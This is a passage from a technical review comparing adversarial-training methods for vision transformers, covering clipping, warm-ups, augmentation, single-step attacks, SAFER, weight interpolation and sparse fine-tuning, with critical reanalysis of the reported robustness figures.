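| ResNet50 (CNN) | No | 82.47 | 49.02 | 92.00 | 61.00 |

Without clipping, ViT-B and DeiT-S collapsed at the very beginning of training on both datasets. This effect is so large that error bars are hardly needed, but the differences for Swin-B and the CNN are too small to interpret.

Mo and colleagues concluded that gradient clipping seems necessary for adversarially trained ViTs, but they tested this only with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, and a lower rate might also have prevented the collapse. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained a DeiT-S on ImageNet without a collapse, using the standard DeiT settings, which do not normally include clipping. They used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a huge gradient does not cause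 an equally large step. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs. Clipping may therefore be essential only for SGD with a high initial learning rate.

### Pre-training

A ViT-B trained from random weights underfitted CIFAR-10. Starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, gave slightly lower robust accuracy than pre-training on ImageNet-1K.

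Shao and colleagues reported that pre-training on larger sets of clean images does not significantly improve robustness. The two results are compatible because clean pre-training adds little robustness by itself but provides starting weights from which adversarial training can fit the data.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar benefit on CIFAR-10 with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches. Their XCiT-S12 reached 39.49% under AutoAttack after 300 epochs from random weights, and 56.14% after pre-training on ImageNet and 20 epochs of fine-tuning. The pre-training was adversarial, so the model was already robust when fine-tuning began. Adding synthetic images to the run from random weights raised robust accuracy to 47.88%, about half the gain from pre-training. XCiT also trained well on ImageNet without pre-training. This suggests that pre-training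 mostly makes up for a small dataset and that transformers don't need it when they have enough images.

### Optimiser and learning-rate schedule

Mo and colleagues compared SGD with AdamW under two schedules. A piecewise schedule holds the learning rate constant and then drops it in steps, while a cyclic one raises it and lowers it again. The accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Optimiser and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, Imagenette |
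|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.16 | 45.20 | 66.80 | 72.40 |
| AdamW, piecewise | 46.76 | 10.00 | 59.40 | 10.00 |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.91 | 45.46 | 66.60 | 74.40 |
| SGD, piecewise | 49.06 | 46.89 | 67.00 | 74.60 |

SGD with a piecewise schedule came first in every column, although it beat AdamW by only one test image for ViT-B on Imagenette. Each optimiser was tested with only one initial learning rate, 0.1 for SGD and 0.0005 for AdamW, so AdamW might do better with more tuning.

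Swin-B had trained without clipping under SGD, but it collapsed on both datasets under AdamW with a piecewise schedule. Whether a run collapses therefore depends on the combination of model, optimiser and schedule. A piecewise schedule usually starts at the maximum learning rate, while a cyclic one starts low, so the collapse probably happens in the first few epochs.

### Two ways to weaken the attack early on

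Mo and colleagues also designed two warm-ups that weaken the training attack during the first epochs. Both rely on the structure of a transformer.

Attention Random Dropping (ARD) changes the gradient that the attacker uses. In block $i$, the attention layer $\mathcal{A}_i$ and the residual path together turn $z_{i-1}$ into $z'_i$, and the rest of the block, $f_i$, turns $z'_i$ into $z_i$. On the way back, ARD multiplies the attention part of the gradient by a random switch $u_i$:

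$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i-1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z'_i}\left(u_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{A}_i}{\partial z_{i-1}} + I\right)$$

The switch is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the residual path. Predictions do not change, and the weight update still uses the full gradient. The probability falls linearly over the first $n_w$ epochs:

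$$p = 1 - \frac{n}{n_w} \quad \text{for epoch } n \le n_w, \qquad p = 0 \text{ afterwards}$$

With $n_w$ = 10, $p$ is 0.7 in epoch 3, so a 12-block model loses the attention gradient in 8.4 blocks on average. The paper's pseudocode sets the switch to 1 with probability $p$, which would reverse the schedule. The equations are probably correct, since they match the verbal description.

ARD can disable the attack on a standard ViT entirely. The class token receives patch information only through attention, so if all 12 switches are 0, no gradient reaches the pixels and PGD leaves the image at its random starting point. At $p$ = 0.9, this happens with probability $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. Early in the warm-up, the model therefore trains partly on images with only random noise added.

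Perturbation Random Masking (PRM) erases part of the perturbation before each attack step:

$$\delta' = M \odot \delta, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta'} L(f(x+\delta'), y))\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 0 on a randomly chosen share $k$ of the patches and 1 on the others, and $k$ follows the same linear schedule as $p$. A CIFAR-10 image has 64 patches, so at $k$ = 0.7 PRM resets the perturbation on 44 of them before every step. The step then perturbs all 64 patches, so even a reset patch receives one step of 2/255. At $k$ = 1, the whole attack is equivalent to one step of 2/255 from the clean image. PRM thus starts with a very weak attack and gradually turns it into full ten-step PGD.

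Some of the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, with CutMix and Mixup as additional augmentations:

| Model | Clean, no warm-up | AutoAttack, no warm-up | AutoAttack, ARD | AutoAttack, PRM | Clean, both | AutoAttack, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConViT-S | 54.03 | 30.60 | 48.71 | 48.72 | 84.32 | 48.85 |
| ConViT-B | 61.54 | 34.21 | 49.16 | 49.28 | 85.80 | 49.33 |
| DeiT-Ti | 75.46 | 43.62 | 45.45 | 45.68 | 79.60 | 45.99 |
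| DeiT-S | 81.43 | 47.40 | 47.55 | 48.27 | 83.04 | 48.34 |
| ViT-B | 83.16 | 49.06 | 49.65 | 50.01 | 84.90 | 50.03 |
| Swin-B | 83.36 | 46.89 | 44.38 | 47.25 | 84.16 | 47.50 |

ConViT is a ViT whose attention layers initially give more weight to nearby patches, similar to a convolution. With both warm-ups, ConViT-S gained 18 points under AutoAttack and 30 points on clean images. ViT-B, DeiT-S and Swin-B, which had trained well from the start, gained at most 1 point under AutoAttack and 1 to 2 points on clean images. The warm-ups evidently help mainly in runs that would otherwise go badly.

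The improvement in ConViT-S is probably real. PGD-20 accuracy exceeded AutoAttack accuracy by about 4 points both before and after the change, whereas gradient masking would normally widen that gap. Without the warm-ups, the model seems to have underfit, since its accuracy was low but well above chance. This problem also depended on the dataset. On Imagenette, ConViT-S reached 61.60% accuracy under AutoAttack without a warm-up and 67.60% with both.

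I have less confidence in the gains of a point or less, because Mo and colleagues tried four warm-up lengths for every combination of model and method and reported the best result. This favours the new methods over a baseline with nothing to tune. ARD alone also lowered Swin-B's robust accuracy by 2.5 points.

ARD and PRM work differently, yet they brought ConViT-S to almost exactly the same robust accuracy, so a weak attack in the first epochs may be all that matters. Mo and colleagues did not include the obvious control, which is to raise the perturbation budget gradually without masking or dropping.

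Mo and colleagues ran both warm-ups together on ImageNet-1K with a perturbation budget of 4/255, training for only ten epochs. ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 28.81% to 34.62%, and its clean accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10%. Swin-B, which had a much higher baseline, improved only from 37.91% to 38.61% under AutoAttack. The warm-ups also helped when the standard loss was replaced with TRADES or with MART, which puts more weight on misclassified images.

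### A lighter recipe for ImageNet

Debenedetti and colleagues tested gradually increasing the budget. They started from the usual recipe for training transformers on clean images, which combines four strong augmentations. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, RandAugment applies random changes such as rotation, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle.

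To save computation, the ablations used 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and XCiT-N12, a 3-million-parameter model. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and the test attack was APGD-CE. Raising the budget linearly over the first 20 epochs increased robust accuracy from 30.48% to 34.88% and clean accuracy from 48.46% to 56.10%. This supports the idea that weakening the attack early in training helps even without ARD or PRM.

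They then tried all 16 combinations of the four augmentations. With none of them, the model reached 66.78% clean and 39.22% robust accuracy. With all four, clean accuracy was about 56% and robust accuracy was 35.38%. Random Erasing alone made no difference to robustness, and every other combination did worse than using none. A weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value, raised robust accuracy further, to 42.02%.

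The changes carried over to the full ImageNet-1K dataset with the larger XCiT-S12. In per cent:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| + budget warm-up over 10 epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| + only light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

Robust accuracy rose by 13 points with no loss of clean accuracy, and most of the gain came from removing the strong augmentations. The budget warm-up contributed less than a point, so its benefit on the small model did not carry over well to the larger one. Debenedetti and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. After the two APGD attacks, the model still classified 2,345 of 5,000 test images correctly. FAB caused it to misclassify only one of these, and Square Attack caused no further errors.

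Their recipe also prevented some collapses. ConvNeXt-T, a modern CNN, collapsed under the usual recipe with and without the budget warm-up, so training collapse is not confined to transformers. With light augmentation and high weight decay, the same model reached 44.44% under AutoAttack. PoolFormer-M12, which replaces attention with simple averaging, collapsed at the higher weight decay, so they kept its weight decay at 0.05.

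An earlier group found that training DeiT-S on ImageNet collapsed with strong augmentation. They solved this by increasing the augmentation gradually, and the model reached 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same model with full augmentation from the first epoch and got 32.70% without a collapse. They suspected that their longer learning-rate warm-up, ten epochs instead of five, prevented the collapse. Their light recipe raised accuracy to 37.90%.

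### Why strong augmentation might hurt

Adversarial training already makes the learning problem harder, and Debenedetti and colleagues argued that heavily altered images use up model capacity without improving generalisation. They also found that strong augmentation weakened the training attack. They measured the effectiveness of a $k$-step attack by comparing its loss with that of a 200-step attack, which they treated as close to the maximum:

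$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

If one attack step raises the loss to 1.5 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, $d_1$ is −0.25. The closer $d_1$ is to zero, the more nearly the one-step attack matches the 200-step attack. One-step attacks were far less effective on an XCiT-S12 trained with the usual augmentation than on one trained with the light recipe.

This matters because they used a single attack step in most of their training runs. Mo and colleagues used ten steps, so they would have lost less from this effect.

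### How far the two recipes disagree

Both groups found RandAugment harmful. They disagree about CutMix and Mixup, which Mo and colleagues recommended and Debenedetti and colleagues dropped. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. These are the changes, in percentage points, from adding both CutMix and Mixup to light augmentation:

| Dataset | Approximate number of training images | Model | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
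|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 12,000 | ViT-B | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| Imagenette | 12,000 | Swin-B | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | ViT-B | +0.7 | −2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Swin-B | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 120,000 | XCiT-N12 | −1.0 | −4.7 |

Dataset size could explain this pattern, because augmentation adds variety, which helps more when the dataset is small. Consistent with this, all four augmentations together lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points on 100 ImageNet classes and by more than 9 points on all of ImageNet.

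Several other things changed along with the dataset, though. ViT-B has nearly 30 times as many parameters as XCiT-N12 and started from pre-trained weights, so it was much less likely to underfit. The two groups also used different budgets, optimisers and training attacks. To settle the question, someone would have to train one model on ImageNet subsets of different sizes and keep everything else the same.

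Debenedetti and colleagues used AdamW throughout and did not compare it with SGD, so the recipes do not really conflict on the optimiser. Low weight decay is unlikely to explain AdamW's weaker results in the earlier study, since Mo and colleagues set it to 0.3.

### Training with a single attack step

Training with ten-step PGD takes a lot of compute, so researchers keep returning to single-step attacks despite the risk of catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a typical case in which FGSM accuracy jumped around epoch 13 while accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped.

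Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023), in *Blacksmith*, tested whether remedies developed for CNNs work on transformers. RS-FGSM starts the single step from a random point. N-FGSM adds more noise than that and does not pull the result back into the budget. They fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with three random seeds per method, then measured accuracy under 30-step PGD. The means and standard deviations, in per cent, with the training time:

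| Training attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.9 ± 14.1 | 16.4 ± 2.2 | 4.0 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.2 ± 0.9 | 7.6 ± 10.8 | 4.0 |
| N-FGSM | 31.4 ± 22.2 | 21.3 ± 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Two-step PGD | 43.5 ± 0.1 | 15.9 ± 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Blacksmith | 42.1 ± 0.6 | 22.0 ± 0.4 | 3.9 |

The large standard deviations come from runs that either worked or failed completely. The FGSM figures at 8/255 are only possible if one run reached about 30% and the other two ended at zero. The N-FGSM figures at 8/255 are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at zero. If so, N-FGSM was the most robust method in that column whenever it did not fail. It also had the highest robust accuracy in a separate test on the smaller ViT-S, with some loss of clean accuracy.

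The learning-rate schedule also mattered a great deal. RS-FGSM at 8/255 fell from 43.2% to zero in all three runs when Salmani and colleagues replaced the step schedule with a cyclic one. Two-step PGD at 16/255 was unreliable with the cyclic schedule but reached a steady 20.2% with the step schedule.

The proposed method, Blacksmith, randomly alternates between ordinary FGSM training of the whole network and a partial update. The partial update runs two-step PGD through roughly the first half of the layers, skips the rest, and updates only that half. Both take about as long as single-step training. The reasoning is that later layers can hardly repair a signal that an attack has already distorted in the early layers. Blacksmith did not suffer catastrophic overfitting in any run, and a variant with random starts reached 44.5% at 8/255 and 24.2% at 16/255.

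Blacksmith reached 40.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 49.1% for the ViT-B that Mo and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD. The set-ups differ, and Blacksmith had higher clean accuracy (88.7% against 83.2%), but the gap suggests that faster training loses a fair amount of robustness even when it is stable. Ten-step PGD took Salmani and colleagues 17.7 hours, about four and a half times as long as Blacksmith.

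*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) presents another technique for reducing training time. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, it improves on one-step FGSM, but its use of the standard DeiT recipe may have limited the results.

On ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues needed only one attack step to train XCiT-S12 and the larger XCiT-M12 at 4/255, but they ran into problems with the still larger XCiT-L12. Its accuracy was higher than XCiT-M12's under ten-step PGD (52.22% vs. 51.50%) but lower under APGD-CE (46.14% vs. 47.58%). Adding a second attack step during training raised XCiT-L12's AutoAttack accuracy from 43.78% to 47.60%. At 8/255, even XCiT-S12 showed strong label leaking, meaning that the model learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation itself. Training with two steps fixed this too.

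*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response in a model. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an early warning sign in single-step training generally. Before the model loses robustness, the attack step lowers the loss on a few adversarial examples instead of raising it. A penalty that suppresses these examples reportedly prevents the failure with almost no extra computation. Salmani and colleagues observed a different signal in ViT-B, where the second half of the network suddenly amplified perturbations much more in epoch 8, the same epoch in which N-FGSM training failed.

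## Comparisons of methods that restrict or smooth weight updates

Gradient clipping limits how far a single update can move the weights. Later methods control which weights can change or how much of each epoch's change to keep. Most of them target robust overfitting, although Mo and colleagues found only weak signs of it in their longer transformer runs.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Two trained models can have the same loss and still differ in how fast the loss rises when their weights change slightly. A model's sharpness is the largest rise within a radius $\rho$ of its weights $w$:

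$$\gamma = \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v) - L(w)$$

If a model has a single weight and its loss is $0.1 + 50w^2$, moving the weight from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.6. With the flatter loss $0.1 + 0.5w^2$, the same move raises it only to 0.105. The best weights for the test images usually differ slightly from the best weights for the training images, and this mismatch raises the loss of a flat model less. The theory behind the method bounds the gap between test and training loss by the sharpness plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to $\rho$. Since this is only an upper bound, a sharp model may still generalise well.

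Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat solutions. Each update first moves the weights $w$ uphill by $v = \rho\, g/\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. It then computes a new gradient at $w+v$ and applies it to the original weights, which requires one extra backward pass. Adversarial training with SAM therefore trains the model under perturbations to both the pixels and the weights.

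### How SAFER selects and trains layers

Applying SAM to a whole transformer makes a difficult optimisation problem harder still, according to Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*. Their algorithm confines it to a few layers:

1. Train the whole model adversarially for some epochs.
2. Attack one batch of images and compute the gradient of the loss for each layer. The length of that gradient is the layer's sharpness score.
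3. Freeze all layers except the roughly 5% with the highest scores.
4. Train those layers with SAM for ten epochs, then go back to step 2.

The score comes from a first-order approximation. A small change $v$ to the weights $w_i$ of layer $i$ raises the adversarial loss by about $v$ times the gradient, and the rise is largest when $v$ points along the gradient. The sharpness is then

$$\gamma_i \approx \rho\,\left\|\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\partial w_i}\right\|_2$$

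One backward pass gives the scores for all layers, and a small batch is enough to rank them. On CIFAR-10, at least four of the five highest-ranked layers of DeiT-Ti stayed the same when the batch grew from 50 to 500 images. The extra backward pass for SAM adds little training time, because most of that time is spent generating adversarial examples. An epoch took 298 seconds, compared with 290 for ordinary adversarial training.

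The score depends on how a layer's weights are scaled. Doubling an attention layer's value matrix and halving the projection that follows it leaves every prediction unchanged, but halves the value matrix's gradient and doubles the projection's. A high score is therefore not clear proof that a layer is prone to overfitting.

DeiT-Ti reached 50.12% accuracy under AutoAttack when Gopal and colleagues selected layers by sharpness, but only 45.38% when they picked layers at random, about the same as with SAM on the whole model (45.12%). The whole-model phase at the start also helps, since a model trained with SAFER from the first epoch converged much more slowly.

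### SAFER's scores under PGD and AutoAttack

These are some of the CIFAR-10 results that Gopal and colleagues report, in per cent, next to the warm-ups of Mo and colleagues (Attention Random Dropping and Perturbation Random Masking):

| Model | Warm-ups, clean | Warm-ups, PGD-20 | Warm-ups, AutoAttack | SAFER, clean | SAFER, PGD-20 | SAFER, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 79.60 | 50.33 | 45.99 | 82.36 | 68.50 | 50.12 |
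| DeiT-S | 83.04 | 52.52 | 48.34 | 86.01 | 70.26 | 51.58 |
| ViT-B | 84.90 | 53.80 | 50.03 | 86.12 | 71.95 | 53.51 |
| ConViT-B | 85.80 | 53.36 | 49.33 | 88.91 | 56.21 | 51.51 |
| Swin-B | 84.16 | 51.47 | 47.50 | 86.78 | 53.65 | 52.00 |

SAFER raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy by 18 points under PGD-20 but only 4 under AutoAttack, which widened the gap between the two accuracies from about 4 points with the warm-ups to 18. All four plain ViT and DeiT models in the paper have a gap of this size on CIFAR-10, but the ConViT and Swin models do not, and on Imagenette the gap is below 5 points for every model. The AutoAttack gains of 1 to 5 points are therefore more reliable than the gains of "as high as 20%" in the paper's abstract, which are probably an artefact of a weak attack.

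Choosing layers at random produced an even wider gap on DeiT-Ti, 65.46% against 45.38%, so PGD-20's failure on this model does not depend on choosing the sharpest layers.

Gopal and colleagues argue that gradient masking is absent because black-box attacks, which they made on one model and transferred to another, did less damage than white-box attacks. This holds when the same attack is used in both settings. DeiT-Ti kept 72% to 76% accuracy on PGD-20 examples from other models, compared with 68.50% under white-box PGD-20. But it kept only 52% to 56% on AutoAttack examples from other models. Transferred AutoAttack, which had no access to DeiT-Ti's gradients, thus did more damage than white-box PGD-20, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. The same reversal occurs for DeiT-S and ViT-S, but not for Swin-B, whose PGD-20 and AutoAttack scores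 are close.

Another problem is that the baselines seem to come from a different experiment. Gopal and colleagues state that they ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest accuracy. But their AutoAttack figures for plain adversarial training of ViT-B, Swin-B and Swin-S match those published by Mo and colleagues to the second decimal on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, as do the warm-up results in the table above. New training runs would be very unlikely to produce such exact matches.

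The copying matters because Gopal and colleagues used a budget of 0.03, while Mo and colleagues used 8/255, or 0.0314, a difference of about a third of a brightness level. With the warm-ups, DeiT-Ti loses 34 points between a budget of zero and 8 levels, or 4.2 points per level on average. If AutoAttack also ran at 0.03, the smaller budget would account for roughly 1.5 of the 4 points that SAFER gained. However, reporting the worst of ten runs understates SAFER's advantage.

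The comparison with SAM applied to the whole model avoids both problems, because its figures do not come from the earlier paper. SAFER's lead under AutoAttack is 1.7 points for ViT-B, 2.0 for ViT-S, 2.9 for Swin-S and about 5 for DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and ConViT-S. The ConViT-S figure is somewhat doubtful, because with whole-model SAM that model has 38.65% accuracy under PGD-20 and 45.02% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger test. Six other entries in the same table also show higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, mostly by 1 to 3 points.

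The comparison with RiFT and CLAT, two earlier methods that fine-tune selected layers of CNNs, also uses only PGD-20. SAFER beats CLAT by less than 2 points on both CNNs, but by 22 points on DeiT-Ti and 23 on ViT-S. Most of the lead on transformers likely has the same cause as the gap to AutoAttack. But RiFT and CLAT lowered the transformers' PGD-20 accuracy below that of plain adversarial training, so selection rules designed for CNNs may work poorly on transformers.

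### Averaging the weights between epochs

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, let every weight move but undo part of the movement after each epoch. They started from a small artificial problem, two noisy rings of points that a network has to separate. Robust accuracy oscillated during adversarial training, and the sudden drops coincided with large shifts of the decision boundary within a single epoch. Their remedy is to mix the weights $\theta_n$ at the end of epoch $n$ with the mixed weights $\theta'_{n-1}$ of the epoch before:

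$$\theta'_n = \lambda_n\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda_n)\,\theta_n, \qquad \lambda_n = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

Suppose a weight is 1.00 after nine epochs and the tenth moves it to 1.20. With $\lambda_{10}$ = 11/20 = 0.55, the mixed value is 0.55 × 1.00 + 0.45 × 1.20 = 1.09, and the eleventh epoch starts from that value. Mixing keeps 82% of the weight change in the first epoch, 45% in the tenth and 18% in the fortieth. Stochastic weight averaging, an older technique, also averages weights over time, but it stores the average separately, and training continues from the unmixed weights.

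To support the method, Liu and colleagues prove that, to first order, the mixed model's predictions differ from those of the previous epoch by $1-\lambda$ times as much as the unmixed model's would. This is true of any small step in the same direction, so the theorem explains why the decision boundary moves more slowly but not why the model should generalise better. They reject the simpler option of lowering the learning rate, arguing that it would slow convergence and cause overfitting later, but they did not train a transformer at a lower rate to test this.

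The evidence that interpolation and a new loss term reduce overfitting comes from CNNs. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training reached 46.33% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint but fell to 41.36% by the last epoch. With interpolation and the new loss term, accuracy was 48.80% at the best checkpoint and 47.97% at the last.

The new loss term compares the logits $f(x)$ of a clean image with the logits $f(x')$ of its adversarial version. An older method, adversarial logit pairing, penalises the squared distance between the two. Liu and colleagues first scale both sets of logits to length 1:

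$$L_{\mathrm{NMSE}} = (1-p_{\mathrm{clean}})\left\| \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|_2} - \frac{f(x')}{\|f(x')\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class on the clean image, so images with uncertain predictions count more. If the clean logits are (4, 1) and the adversarial ones are (2, 0.5), logit pairing gives a penalty of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. The normalised penalty is zero because the two sets of logits have the same proportions, even though the attack has lowered the model's confidence without changing the ranking of the classes. The full objective adds five times the normalised penalty to the cross-entropy on adversarial examples.

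On the ResNet-18, the normalised loss without interpolation reached 84.77% clean and 46.60% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 79.74% and 46.13% for logit pairing and 84.28% and 46.33% for plain adversarial training. The normalisation therefore avoids the drop in clean accuracy seen with logit pairing, but the loss adds very little robustness on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gain over plain adversarial training was about 1 point.

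For transformers, Liu and colleagues added interpolation to the two warm-ups and followed the training settings of Mo and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

| Model | Warm-ups, clean | Warm-ups, PGD-20 | Warm-ups, AutoAttack | With interpolation, clean | With interpolation, PGD-20 | With interpolation, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConViT-B | 85.21 | 53.25 | 49.01 | 87.50 | 56.25 | 51.86 |
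| ViT-B | 84.64 | 53.44 | 49.67 | 87.83 | 56.34 | 52.27 |
| DeiT-S | 83.08 | 52.28 | 47.92 | 83.22 | 53.55 | 49.31 |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.9 points, and clean accuracy did not fall for any of the three models. Interpolation also raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 to 2.8 points when TRADES or MART replaced the standard loss. PGD-20 accuracy stayed about 4 points above AutoAttack accuracy throughout, so these gains do not have the inconsistency found in SAFER's results. The baselines appear to have been rerun, since they differ from the figures of Mo and colleagues by 0.1 to 0.4 points. This difference roughly indicates the variation between training runs and is well below the gains in the table.

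SAFER's ViT-B reached 53.51% and the interpolated ViT-B 52.27%, but the smaller budget could explain the difference. The interpolation result is better supported, though it remains unclear why interpolation works on transformers. Liu and colleagues tested it on transformers only in combination with the warm-ups, and they compared best and final checkpoints only for the ResNet-18. Averaging may simply remove noise from the weights of a model that had not overfitted.

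### Training a few per cent of the weights

Some researchers freeze most of the model mainly to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 32, it trains 2 × 768 × 32 = 49,152 parameters, about 8% of the original 589,824. Prompt tuning trains a few extra input vectors for a frozen transformer. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* reports that earlier defences suffer from gradient masking with prompt tuning and fail against attacks designed for them.

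Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, choose individual weights from all over the network. They run one epoch of adversarial training, add up the absolute gradient of each weight, and keep the top 5% trainable. The search covers only the attention and MLP matrices. The selection then stays fixed while the model trains for 40 epochs. Some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in per cent:

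| Model | Method | Trained weights | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | All weights | 85.2 million | 85.04 | 43.60 | 41.16 |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51 | 41.58 | 38.63 |
| ViT-B | Sparse | 3.1 million | 82.55 | 44.41 | 41.61 |
| ViT-S | All weights | 21.4 million | 83.09 | 42.60 | 40.53 |
| ViT-S | LoRA | 1.1 million | 75.57 | 38.50 | 34.97 |
| ViT-S | Sparse | 0.8 million | 78.13 | 41.49 | 38.47 |
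| Swin-B | All weights | 85.9 million | 72.00 | 39.03 | 35.92 |
| Swin-B | LoRA | 5.9 million | 67.29 | 33.38 | 29.85 |
| Swin-B | Sparse | 4.1 million | 67.37 | 37.05 | 33.20 |

Sparse fine-tuning beat LoRA under AutoAttack by about 3 points on each model. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the advantage was much larger. ViT-B reached 14.34% with sparse fine-tuning, 4.89% with LoRA and 14.92% with full training.

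Wang and colleagues also conclude that sparse training can be more robust than full training, which they attribute to reduced robust overfitting. The evidence is weak because it rests mainly on ViT-B, where the difference under AutoAttack is less than half a point. On the other two models, full training was 2 to 3 points better. The full-training baseline is also weak. Mo and colleagues trained a ViT-B with the same pre-training data, budget and number of epochs and reached 49.06%, nearly 8 points more. Their Swin-B had a clean accuracy of 83.36%, compared with 72.00% for Wang and colleagues' model. Sparse fine-tuning may well match a good baseline, but these experiments do not show that it does.

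LoRA seems to do far better in the SAFER paper. Gopal and colleagues report 60.70% for a ViT-B with LoRA and plain adversarial training, nearly 8 points above the same model with all weights trained. But they tested their LoRA models only with PGD-20, and PGD-20 and AutoAttack scores differ greatly on these kinds of models. The results of Wang and colleagues are more believable because their PGD-20 and AutoAttack scores stay within about 4 points of each other, and LoRA scores lower than full training under both attacks.

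Robust accuracy depended heavily on which weights were trained. On ViT-B, accuracy under PGD-20 was 11.92% when a random 5% of weights were trained, 25.36% when the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images were trained, and 44.41% when the 5% were chosen by adversarial gradients instead. SAFER lost much less from random selection, probably because its models had already been adversarially trained before most layers were frozen, whereas Wang and colleagues start from weights trained only on clean images.

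The selected weights hardly depend on the attack. Selections made with PGD-20, PGD-100, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner loss overlapped by 83% to 92%. They change more over time, and by the tenth epoch only 56% of the original selection would still have been selected. SAFER selects weights again during training, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

Sparse training saves memory but no time, because every step still computes the full gradient and then discards most of it. For ViT-B, it reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, while 40 epochs took about 4.8 hours with or without it. LoRA needed 6.13 GiB and 7.1 hours. For ViT-H (632 million weights) with the Adam optimiser, the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser data is calculated to fall from 9.4 to 4.9 GiB.

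### Where in the network robustness sits

The layers that SAFER scores highest in DeiT-Ti have indices 11, 10, 13, 8 and 16. Each of the model's 12 blocks contributes several indices, because Gopal and colleagues score attention layers, projections and MLPs separately. Indices 8 to 16 lie in roughly the second to fifth blocks if a block counts as four layers, and extend to the eighth if it counts as two. Either way, the highest-scoring layers probably don't include the patch embedding or the first block.

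Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, locate robustness at the start of the network. They studied CLIP, which pairs an image transformer with a text encoder and classifies an image by finding the best-matching description. Starting from the input, they replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP one after another with those of FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned version. On the Caltech256 dataset at 4/255, the ordinary model had 0% robust accuracy. Replacing the patch embedding alone raised this to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

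FARE's patch embedding responds more to coarse patterns and less to fine ones, which would filter out part of an adversarial perturbation. The output of its first attention layer also varies little with the image. Nie and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the layer's output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in the ordinary CLIP. On Flowers102, which FARE was not trained on, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

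They turned this into a defence that needs no training. It blurs the input slightly and replaces the output of the first attention layer with a constant that they obtain from a white image. Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 48.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 66.2%. Several details suggest that the attacks were too weak:

- Plain PGD left this defence with 39.2%, although AutoAttack should be at least as strong.
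- The averages reported for AutoAttack are identical to those for APGD-CE, so they may reflect only one of its four attacks.
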